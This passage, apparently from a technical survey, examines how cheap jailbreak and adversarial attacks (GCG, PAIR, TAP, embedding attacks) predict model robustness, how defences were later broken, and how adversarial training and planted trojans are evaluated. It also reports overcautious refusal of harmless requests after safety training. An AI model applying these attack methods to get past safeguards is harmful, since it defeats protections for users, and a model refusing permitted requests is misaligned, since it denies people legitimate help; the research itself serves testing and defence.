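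Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes a single forward pass. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies per query and searched them for a keyword that signals useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they could predict whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Sampling this much takes far more compute than a single forward pass, though a tester could stop early on queries that are clearly not among the most dangerous.

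The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, but attackers who adjust to refusals will send different ones. The forecasts also cover at most three orders of magnitude more queries than the test set. Popular models handle billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 queries would have to cover six orders of magnitude or more, and nobody has checked the formula over that range.

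### More replies or a better prompt

SABER and Biroli's model apply to attempts that don't build on one another, unlike the steps of a search such as GCG. In the sampling study described earlier, Beyer and colleagues also examined why such searches work so well when they take fewer steps and sample more replies.

For five attacks, they compared 50 replies to the prompt at each step with 50 replies to the first prompt. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found prompts that worked better than the first. Much of the other attacks' success seems to come from the number of tries. GCG mainly made refusals rarer. When the model complied, its replies were no more likely to be seriously harmful than before.

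The first few steps of GCG may add nothing. After five steps with the usual loss, 50 replies from Llama 3.1 8B included a harmful one for 46% of requests, the same as 50 replies to the plain request. A different loss, which makes the first token of the reply as unpredictable as possible, reached 64% after five steps. Five steps and 50 replies take about as much compute as 485 replies, or about one forty-fifth of a 250-step search. On the model with circuit breakers, the new loss reached only 3% and the usual loss 7%, so a short search with a single loss is a risky way to compare models.

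He and colleagues compared attacks that were allowed the same number of calls to the target model. Within five calls, TAP, which uses a second language model to develop several lines of rewritten requests, broke 60.5% of HarmBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, while random text changes broke 43.5%. After 100 calls, TAP had broken 91.5% and the random changes 96.0%. A tester who chose the stronger attack in a five-call trial would therefore have chosen the one that found fewer failures after 100 calls.

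The attacks also disagree about which models are safest:

| Target model | Random text changes, 100 calls | TAP, 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 85.0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.6. Five models are too few for a precise figure, but GPT-4o is the most resistant model in one column and near the middle of the other. If results from one strong attack predict results from another this poorly, a short test can't predict both well. This is a good reason to compare proxy scores with a suite of attacks, as in the study of 33 models, and to be wary of proxy scores checked against only one attack.

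### From a score to a diagnosis

Proxy scores are much better at ranking models than at estimating failure rates. Even after a tester has fitted a line to results from the full suite, a linear correlation of 0.87 leaves a typical error of about half the standard deviation of the models' true rates. If that standard deviation is 30 percentage points, the typical error is 15. With the correlation of 0.62 for direct prompting on the Llama 3 8B versions, it would be 24 points, which is not much better than guessing the average every time.

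SABER estimates success rates more accurately, but only for the attack used to generate the sampled attempts. A precise forecast for 1,000 random text changes doesn't cover what GCG or a patient human attacker might achieve.

The short tests also produce few failing inputs. A success rate below 5% on 300 requests yields fewer than 15. The embedding attack produces vectors instead of text, and a prefilled answer works only where the service lets users write the start of the model's reply. Jones and colleagues' method is more useful here because it identifies the queries most likely to cause harm. A developer can read those queries and look for common features before any of them causes a failure in use.

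Developers can't tell from a single score why a model fails, since two versions with the same success rate may have different faults. A better score is also weak evidence that a repair has worked, because once developers train a model until its score on the short test improves, the correlation measured on other models may no longer apply to it.

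## Models that pass weak attacks and fail strong ones

If an attack that takes little compute rarely succeeds, the model may have few failing inputs, or something in the model may be keeping that particular attack from finding them. Many image classifiers have looked robust for the second reason, usually because gradient masking left the attack without useful gradients.

### Flat losses and noisy ones

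A toy classifier whose input is a single pixel shows how gradient masking works. As a defence, it rounds the pixel's value to the nearest multiple of 10. Its score for "dog" is the rounded value minus 105, and it outputs "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if not. The pixel starts at 100, and an attacker may move it by up to 8.

If a classifier rounds each pixel to the nearest 10, moving a pixel from 100 to 100.1 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But at 106 the pixel rounds to 110, and the classifier mislabels the image as "dog". The model appears robust because PGD misses this failure, which is only 6 units away.

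In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) get a usable gradient by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and leaving it out of the backward pass. The gradient is then 1, so the attack brightens the pixel in steps of 2, to 102, 104 and then 106, where it succeeds.

A noisy loss can mislead an attack too. Suppose that a change of δ to the pixel gives the loss

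0.1 × δ + 0.2 × sin(50 × δ)

and that the model fails once the loss passes 0.5. At δ = 8 the loss is about 0.63, so the model fails there. The ripple hardly affects the model's answers, but it dominates the slope, which swings between −9.9 and 10.1. The slope is positive at only 50.3% of points, so following it is little better than tossing a coin. With one pixel, a random search would soon reach the failing value anyway, but random changes to a whole picture mostly cancel out.

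Averaging the slope over many nearby points removes the ripple and leaves the true trend of 0.1, but it takes far more compute. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) averaged over 2,000 sampled points to attack a k-winners-take-all network. The averaging, more steps and a bug fix together lowered the network's robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. If each point needs its own gradient, one averaged step takes as much compute as 2,000 ordinary steps.

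### Defences that later attacks broke

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared robust because they made the model's gradients useless to attackers. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their reported accuracy held up.

Some of the original tests used very weak attacks. The developers of a defence that randomly switches off neurons had attacked it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step, fixed a numerical fault, and reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture. Its developers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an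 attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

These were adaptive attacks, each designed by someone who had studied the defence. That takes an expert's time, and Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate part of the work. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, is different from the 2022 attack with almost the same name. It first searches for layers it can remove or approximate to get better gradients. It then tries combinations of known attacks, settings and loss functions, and builds a sequence of up to three attacks.

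To save compute, the search tests 64 combinations on 100 images, the best 16 on 200, and the best four on 400. This takes 11,200 single-image attacks for each place in the sequence, compared with 640,000 for testing all 64 combinations on the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

Yao and colleagues ran the tool on 24 defences. On ten of them, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. The largest gain was on a defence that rejects suspicious inputs. Its robust accuracy was 77.6% under AutoAttack, 39.5% under a sequence of three attacks, and 26.9% under a sequence of eight.

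Results for five leading networks with plain adversarial training changed by at most 0.08 percentage points. The adaptive search alone took about as long on these networks as running AutoAttack. A fixed suite of attacks is therefore enough for familiar kinds of model, and an adaptive search is worth the compute mainly when the defence is new.

Language models have also withstood weak attacks and failed against stronger ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to overcome 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. In *Claudini*, attack algorithms written by AI agents reached an 80% success rate against a model that screens requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier algorithm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find faults, regularly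 misses them before release.

### Qwen3-4B before and after safety training

Most of those cases involve a defence that someone added to a model. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attacks gave conflicting results on two versions of an ordinary chat model, Qwen3-4B and a version with further safety training. The table shows success rates within ten steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | Original, HarmBench | Safety-trained, HarmBench | Original, JailbreakBench | Safety-trained, JailbreakBench |
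|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewritten prompts) | 98% | 75% | 96% | 74% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 83% | 84% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | 28% | 63% |

On HarmBench, the safety-trained version looks safer than the original under both of the attacks that need less compute than GCG, but GCG breaks it almost twice as often as it breaks the original. A tester who ran only those two attacks would have ranked the models in the wrong order for GCG. The margins of error are at most three points, so chance can't explain the reversal.

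Which model looks more robust can depend on the compute budget, even within one attack. With little compute, PAIR did better against the safety-trained version than against the original, but the original became the easier target when PAIR had more compute.

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data. The safety training used adversarial prompts in natural language, while GCG produces strings that no person would write. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Their own figures also give some reason to doubt it. GCG reached 50% risk on the safety-trained version after 189 TFLOPs. By the formula given earlier, a step on a model of this size takes about 105 TFLOPs, so half of the requests had succeeded after roughly two steps, when nearly all of the 20 exclamation marks that GCG starts with were still there.

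The model may handle odd punctuation badly, or the judge may have wrongly flagged some of its replies. To find out, a tester could send each request with 20 exclamation marks, without running a search, and have people read the replies. This would take one reply per request.

GCG also had only 1/200 of its normal query budget in this comparison. Nasr and colleagues give the normal budget as 500 steps of 512 queries each. Nobody has shown which version would be easier to break with the full budget.

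It also isn't clear that the safety-trained version is worse overall. The best single attack on each model succeeds on 98% of HarmBench requests to the original and 83% to the safety-trained version, so by that measure the cheap attacks ranked the two models correctly. But an attacker could also try all three attacks on every request. If their successes were independent, at least one would work on about 99% of requests to the safety-trained version and almost 100% to the original, so the two would be almost equally vulnerable. The attacks probably succeed on many of the same requests, which would put the true figure for the safety-trained version between 83% and 99%. Counting the requests that at least one attack broke would settle this without any new runs.

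### What selection and training do to a proxy score

Even an accurate proxy score becomes less informative when a developer uses it to pick the best of many models. Suppose proxy scores and true robustness both follow bell curves, with a linear correlation of 0.9. Among the tenth of the models with the best proxy scores, the correlation is only about 0.65. These models have similar scores, but the errors in those scores are as large as before, so errors account for more of the differences in score. The winner's score is also likely to overstate its robustness.

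Errors in a proxy score can also be systematic. A design that blocks the low-compute attack gets an excellent score, so a developer who compares many designs by that score will tend to pick one that blocks it. For example, thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradients don't work because the row changes in jumps, so the developers designed their own attack and trained the network against it. The network's accuracy under that attack was 80%.

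Athalye and colleagues' stronger attack reduced the accuracy of the network with thermometer encoding to 30%. A network with ordinary adversarial training and no thermometer encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation limit. Choosing between them by published score would have meant picking the more vulnerable network.

A model trained against a weak attack can learn to defeat that attack without becoming more robust, because training favours any change that lowers the loss. Parametric Noise Injection, for example, is a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add during adversarial training. More noise may make the network more robust, but it also makes the attack's gradients less reliable, and either effect can lower the training loss.

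In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested this defence on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. Under ten-step PGD, a network without the noise kept 50.9% accuracy and one with it kept 60.6%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network kept only 44.5%. The defence raised accuracy under the attack without averaging by about ten points but made the network about six points less robust.

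People can reasonably defend proxy scores for uses that don't require certifying that a model is safe. Beyer and colleagues suggest theirs for two such uses, comparing models and choosing promising checkpoints. The ranking also held across training checkpoints in their study of 33 models, so safety training doesn't necessarily make a proxy unreliable. In their abstract, though, they make the stronger claim of predicting "real-world robustness".

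This reply works for a developer who uses the score once, to decide where to use compute on a strong attack. It is weaker for one who trains many versions and repeatedly keeps whichever scores best. Nobody had used the short tests to train or select the checkpoints in that study, so the results don't show how reliable the ranking would remain if developers did. The Qwen3 results are a reason for caution, because proxies are meant to help with decisions like choosing between a model and its safety-trained version.

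### Signs that an attack was too weak

A tester can often detect a weak attack without having a stronger one. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. One is that the attack doesn't succeed more often when larger changes are allowed. With no limit on the changes, an attack should succeed every time, since any picture is allowed. In the rounding example, PGD would still fail with a limit of 255, because the gradient is zero at every point it tries. Another sign is that a single gradient step works better than many, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.

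Giving an attack more compute should also help it until the search has found nearly all the adversarial examples it can. Pintor and colleagues reran the original test of a defence that combines several different networks. The defence's developers had stopped the attack after ten PGD steps, while the loss was still improving. The defence's accuracy was 48% after ten steps and 0% after 100.

A success rate that has stopped rising is harder to interpret. One network in Yao and colleagues' study combined k-winners-take-all with adversarial training. AutoAttack ran for 157 minutes and left 64.9% robust accuracy. The automated search, which allowed each attack at most three seconds per picture, found a sequence that left 63.6%. When they raised the limit to 30 seconds, the search found a sequence that ran for 38 hours and left 17.7%. Someone who had seen only the first two results would have thought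 that further search would barely lower the accuracy.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is another warning sign, since an attacker with the weights can do everything an outsider can. Inputs made on a different network cut the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack cut it only to 80%. The transferred inputs were enough to show that the 80% figure overstated the network's robustness, before anyone had designed the attack that cut accuracy to 30%.

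This sign is harder to interpret for language models. PAIR and the templates see only the model's replies, yet both beat the gradient-based GCG on both versions of Qwen3-4B. The gradients could be misleading, but GCG may also have done worse because searching over tokens is hard and it had only ten steps. Either way, GCG's 36% on the original was far from the worst case.

Large gaps in accuracy between similar attacks are also suspicious. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with the two loss functions that AutoAttack uses, on 100 pictures for each defence. The table shows each defence's accuracy under each attack. The last column shows accuracy under an attack they corrected for the faults they had found.

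| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Auto-PGD, loss that ignores scaling | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Detector of altered inputs | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Rejection of unfamiliar inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Defensive distillation trains a network to give such extreme scores that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss disappears. The other loss avoids this problem but did much worse against the detector. Neither loss is reliable alone, and running both only doubles the compute. Running both helps little in the k-winners-take-all row, where the two losses roughly agree and both miss most of what the corrected attack found.

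Some attacks are weak because of bugs in their code. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last picture of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original test of the k-winners-take-all network, this bug discarded successful attacks on 23% of the pictures. Keeping the best picture instead takes almost no extra compute.

These checks can raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues also tested six published robust classifiers. For each one, an attack that could change the picture without limit failed on at least two of ten pictures, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. But Yao and colleagues' adaptive search, which they ran on 24 defences, lowered the accuracy of one of those six by only 0.02 points. Carmon and others had trained that classifier with extra unlabelled pictures. An attack can get stuck far from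 the original picture and still work well when only small changes are allowed.

The checks can also miss a weak attack. Parametric Noise Injection showed none of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, but its robustness disappeared when Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradients. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers had begun to treat passing the checks as proof.

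Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack more directly by planting a failing input and checking whether the attack finds it. For each picture, they draw random points well inside the allowed range and others on its edge. They replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to tell inner points from edge points. If the new layer gets every point right, each edge point is an adversarial input, because it lies within the limit and gets a different answer from the original picture. They then run the attack on this altered network. They also try about as many random points as the attack made queries, to check that random guessing wouldn't pass the test.

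Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the team broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test. A pass doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough, because real failing inputs may be harder to find than planted ones. But a tester who can't run a stronger attack can at least learn whether the attack they have can find planted failures.

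## Repairing a model with examples from a cheap attack

The obvious way to repair a model is to train it on the inputs it failed on, paired with the right answers. The model may then learn to handle only those inputs, any input the same attack can find, or every input that exploits the same fault. Running the same attack again on the repaired model can rule out the first outcome, but distinguishing between the other two requires attacks that weren't used in the training.

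In adversarial training, most of the compute goes into the repeated search for new examples.

### The compute for a training step

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* counts the compute for training on one CIFAR-10 picture in forward passes. Ordinary training takes 3, and adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes 27:

| Part of the training step | Forward passes |
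|---|---|
| Ten PGD steps, each with a forward pass and a gradient for the picture | 20 |
| A pass on the unaltered picture, which the attack uses for comparison | 1 |
| Passes on the altered and unaltered pictures for the training loss | 2 |
| A backward pass through both, with gradients for the weights | 4 |

The last two rows are for TRADES, a loss that rewards the right answer on the unaltered picture and a similar output on the altered one. Reusing the output for the unaltered picture would save one pass, while cutting the attack to a single step would save 18 passes, leaving 9.

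These savings matter because robust training takes a lot of compute, even on small images. The best model in the same study took more than 10^21 FLOPs to train and kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Matching human performance with current methods would take an estimated 10^30 FLOPs.

### One-step training and its collapse

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks in 2014, but attacks with several smaller steps still broke those networks. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD instead, and that protection has lasted. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to one-step attacks and found that whether the training worked depended on the step's starting point and size. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against changes within the usual limit of 8 and tested them using PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts.

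| Attack used in training | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original picture | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
| One step of 8 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
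| Seven PGD steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

In both failures, every pixel in the training examples changes by exactly 8. A step of 8 from the original picture does this directly. A step of 16 from a random point carries every pixel to the edge of the allowed range or beyond, and the projection moves any that overshoot back to the edge. Because training never includes smaller changes, the network can learn to handle only the largest ones. With a step of 10 from a random point, about three-eighths of the pixels stop short of the edge, so training includes smaller changes too.

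Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as the network overfitting to the weak attack rather than to the training pictures. In one of the paper's runs, accuracy under the one-step attack suddenly rose around the 13th pass through the training data, while accuracy under ten-step PGD suddenly fell. A developer who monitored training only with the one-step attack would have thought the network was becoming more robust.

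*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) explains that the loss suddenly becomes much more curved at the collapse, so one long step no longer finds the failures, but several smaller steps still do.

A random start may only delay the problem. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), one-step training collapsed after about 30 passes through the data, and a faster variant collapsed after about 180. Training with seven PGD steps did not collapse. Another remedy is to run a short PGD test during training and stop when accuracy on it drops. *ZeroGrad* (2021) describes a method that recovers from each collapse by switching to PGD training, which makes training somewhat slower.

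In Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training gave 4.6 points more robust accuracy than their one-step method on the same fast schedule, but took almost six times as long. They nevertheless describe the one-step method as being as effective as PGD training. One-step training is still a usable repair as long as it is monitored with a stronger attack. The pruned copies that He, Lin and colleagues used are also usable with the same monitoring.

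### Testing the repair with a different attack

Researchers usually test image classifiers trained on PGD examples against other attacks that also make small changes to pixels. Attacks on text differ more from one another, so it is easier to see which of them a repair protects against.

Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers on GCG attacks, starting with 8 steps per input and ending with 64. The protection carried over to GCG with 128 steps and to BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time and was the weaker attack in these tests. This held for every model size, and more training kept helping.

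Howe and colleagues also tried the reverse, training on a weak attack and testing with a strong one, GCG. The weak attack adds ten random tokens and tries again with new ones until the model fails. After this training, GCG's success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but large models gained little. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefit from learning something simple, such as how to handle an odd ending, while large models need more sophisticated examples. The amount of training may also matter, because the smallest models trained for as many as 250 rounds and the largest for only five.

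The random attack saved little compute in early rounds. It could make up to 1,024 tries per input, and eight GCG steps with 128 candidates take the same number of forward passes. A poor search can therefore produce poor training examples without saving much compute.

All the training examples had the adversarial text at the end of the prompt. When GCG instead inserted its text 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the start, no model was reliably protected. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once, because changing the start of a prompt means recomputing everything after it. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) also reports that GCG's success in jailbreaking depends strongly on where its tokens are placed. A developer who retests a repaired model only with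 suffixes could easily overestimate how well the repair worked.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared more kinds of attack in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained models on changes made in a single step, then tested them with searches of up to 512 steps and 256 candidates per step. Some of the models were reward models, which score a chatbot's replies. An attack on these models succeeded if the edited version of a rejected reply outscored the preferred reply.

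Reward models were trained on single token swaps chosen with gradients. This reduced the success rate of a long search using such swaps from 95.3% to 68.3%, but swaps proposed by another language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 99.3% before. The same training did not protect rerankers, which sort search results, against inserted sentences. An irrelevant sentence raised a relevant passage's score in 21.1% of cases before training and 21.8% after. Training on inserted sentences cut this rate to 0.2%, but token swaps then succeeded against the reranker slightly sooner, after an average of 52 steps instead of 62.

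Here each kind of example mostly protected against one type of attack. Combining them gave broader protection, and some evidence suggests that it extended to attacks outside the training set. Training a chatbot with a reward model is also a kind of attack, since the chatbot may learn to give replies that score well without being good. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with the original and the repaired reward models. In one comparison, a judge preferred the chatbot trained with the repaired model in 46.1% of cases and the one trained with the original in 39.9%.

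### Training chat models on embedding attacks

For chat models, the saving from a cheap attack is much larger. R2D2, an early method of adversarial training, uses GCG and takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to make one adversarial example. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attack the embeddings instead, with ten passes of each kind. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely while the attack is in place. They report that a whole training run takes 299 times less compute than R2D2. (The totals in their table don't quite fit together. For the main version of their method, the listed batches and passes per example imply a saving of about 166 times.)

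The protection extended to GCG, as it did in the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues. The same fine-tuning without the embedding attack gave no gain in robustness. A single attack step protected about as well as ten, so the collapse seen in image classifiers did not appear in this test. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed this correlation from only four models, all versions of Gemma.

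*MIXAT* (2025) compared several ways of training Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, by testing each resulting model with direct requests and six kinds of attack. The table includes the paper's estimates of training costs. The last column shows results on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse.

| Attack used in training | Training cost | GCG success | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
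|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| GCG (R2D2) | $192 | 0% | 77.5% | 34% |
| Embeddings | $20 | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Activations (two versions) | $8 | 45% and 20% | 97.5% and 52.5% | 93% and 38% |
| Persuasive paraphrases | $9 | 55% | 77.5% | 94% |
| Paraphrases and embeddings | $11 | 12.5% | 15% | 74% |
| Paraphrases, embeddings and GCG | $80 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56% |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but paraphrased requests still worked 65% of the time. Training on paraphrases stopped nearly all paraphrased requests, but GCG still worked 55% of the time. The combination in the second-to-last row applies the embedding attack to paraphrased requests. It cost about a seventeenth as much as R2D2 and did far better when a success by any of the attacks counted against the model.

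Each test used only 40 requests, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Larger ones can also depend on the set-up. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests to the R2D2 model and 10% of requests to their own model. *MIXAT* tested the released versions and reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for Xhonneux and colleagues' model. Such a reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the two studies probably differ in how they ran PAIR, in their judges or in the exact models.

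*MIXAT* also directly tests training on a fixed set of failures, using a version of the combined method that made all its adversarial examples on the original model before training began. With this change, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. (The main table gives 15% instead of 12.5% for Zephyr.) Examples from the original model go out of date as training changes the model, and continuing the search finds failures that the old examples do not cover.

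### Prompts that sound natural

A low failure rate across seven tests can depend on which tests were chosen. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) added an attack based on a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. Given a harmful answer, the diffusion model writes prompts that could plausibly have led to it. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 100 requests to Llama 3 8B.

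| Attack used in training | GCG | PAIR | Random text changes | Diffusion-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% |
| Embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% |
| Activations | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% |
| Paraphrases, embeddings and GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% |
| Diffusion-written prompts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% |
| Diffusion-written prompts and embeddings | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% |

In *MIXAT*, training Llama 3 8B with paraphrases, embeddings and GCG left a worst-case attack success rate of 15%. Here that rate is 77%. The two evaluations use different requests and judges, but the other three columns show that the model still resisted familiar attacks.

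Hu and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two sources of error. An embedding attack thoroughly searches the inputs close to each training request, but a few hundred requests cover little of what people can write. They therefore used the diffusion model to write 1,000 prompts for each harmful answer, kept the 16 most effective, and ran the embedding attack on those. On Llama 3 8B, the share of requests that at least one attack could break fell to 36%. On Qwen2.5 14B, it fell to 18%, compared with 93% after ordinary embedding training.

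Both the choice and the number of prompts mattered. At equal helpfulness, training on the 16 most effective prompts per answer gave 78% robustness to the diffusion attack, while training on the 16 least effective gave 39%. A single effective prompt per answer gave 46%, so a developer can waste compute by training on many weak examples.

This is strong evidence that the model is protected against diffusion-written prompts. It is weak evidence that the underlying fault is gone, because the same kind of generator wrote both the training examples and the test prompts. On the other attacks in the table, the model did about as well as one given ordinary embedding training. Diffusion-written prompts transfer well between models, so they may resemble what real users would try.

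An independent test suggests that the fault remained. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Hu and colleagues' method and three others against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises a request as a coding task. On Llama 3 8B, each of the four training methods lowered a judge's average harmfulness score, out of 100, from 22.3 to between 18.7 and 19.2. Against GCG, they lowered it from 29.8 to between 3.3 and 5.7.

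Chen and colleagues suspect that the usual activation attacks push a model towards only one kind of harmful answer. Their attack searches for many directions to add to the activations at an early layer. For each direction, it measures the average shift it causes in the activations at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. The attack maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix whose columns are these shifts. This norm is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 3 give a norm of 6 if they are at right angles, but about 4.2 if they are identical.

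Some of the resulting directions made the model answer in code, and others made it answer in another language or in the voice of a character, although nobody had supplied examples of these styles. Training on them lowered the CodeChameleon score to 8.3. This is better evidence of a deeper repair than the diffusion results are, because the search used only plain harmful requests. But 8.3 is more than a third of the original score. The seven attacks in the main comparison also did not include diffusion-written prompts.

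Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of the directions. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both worked better than training on a single direction. But they didn't train on 64 similar directions, so the improvement may come from the number of directions instead.

### Refusing more than the attack

A model can also resist attacks by refusing too many requests. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the original Llama 3 8B refused 10% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It refused between 27% and 38% after the four earlier kinds of training, and 20% after Chen and colleagues' own. Mistral 7B stayed below 5% throughout, so the effect depends on the model. Hu and colleagues' method also had this problem. The model trained with it scored 46% for helpfulness on XSTest, the same as with ordinary embedding training,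 compared with 66% for the original model.

General knowledge tests can miss this damage. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that these tests often omit the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message, while safety tests include it. A model may answer exam questions normally without the template but refuse nearly everything with it.

The model trained with R2D2 shows how shallow a repair can be. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me how to build a bomb" but answered when they asked politely with "Could you please explain". It also refused "Tell me a story". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. When *MIXAT* tested it on 40 harmless requests in the same style, it answered 30%, while the released model with embedding training answered 97.5%.

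A developer can test for this fault without running any search, using requests that each need only one reply from the model. Harmful requests in new phrasings show whether the refusals extend beyond the style of the training data, and harmless requests in the old phrasing show whether that style alone triggers them.

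## Planted faults: do adversarial inputs show people what is wrong?

The fault in the R2D2 model was easy to describe because ordinary sentences exposed it. A GCG string can also prove that a model fails, but a developer can't infer anything about the cause from it.

Even when people can make sense of an adversarial input, the model's error can have several explanations. Suppose an image classifier mistakes a bee for a fly after someone pastes a patch of coloured circles onto the photograph. The cause could be the colours, the round shapes, or a fine texture that people don't notice. To find out, a tester has to make new pictures that each share only one of these properties with the patch and see which ones the classifier gets wrong.

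With an ordinary model, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so it is hard to score a diagnosis. Researchers can solve this by planting the fault themselves. One such fault is a trojan, a planted link between a trigger and a wrong output. For example, a classifier with a trojan might label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can count how many people identify it using a particular tool.

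### Searching through an image generator

An attack that adjusts pixels usually produces something that looks like noise, because nothing in the search favours recognisable shapes. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, adjusted the internal activations of BigGAN instead, a network that generates pictures. They call the results feature-level adversaries. The most successful version makes a patch covering a sixteenth of a photograph, and each step runs as follows:

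1. The generator produces a patch from its current activations.
2. The attack blurs, rotates or otherwise distorts the patch at random and pastes it at random places on different photographs.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss and adjusts the generator's activations to make the chosen wrong answer more likely.

The loss has two parts:

loss = average of (−log p) + penalties

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong category, and the average is over photographs, positions and distortions. One penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Others can make the patch look realistic and resemble a definite object outside the target category. A patch that makes the classifier label bees as flies wouldn't teach people much if it showed a fly.

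The readable patches were also more effective. In a comparison of seven versions of the attack, the least effective one adjusted pixels directly, without a generator or any of the extra penalties.

Casper and colleagues then used the patches to predict which objects would fool the network. Patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained colourful balls, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light onto a picture of a bee. The network had been 55% confident that the picture showed a bee, and became 97% confident that it showed a fly. Other patches suggested that adding a blue object would make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, and it did. They also generated pictures that were typical of each category as the network had learned it, but these gave little or no hint of either mistake.

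These tests show that the predicted mistakes exist, but provide little evidence of how often such predictions are right. For most attacks, the researchers allowed themselves up to ten natural pictures to paste and reported results for the six of 50 photographs on which pasting worked best. The whole project took less than 400 hours of compute, mostly on an old type of data-centre GPU.

### Twelve trojans and nine tools

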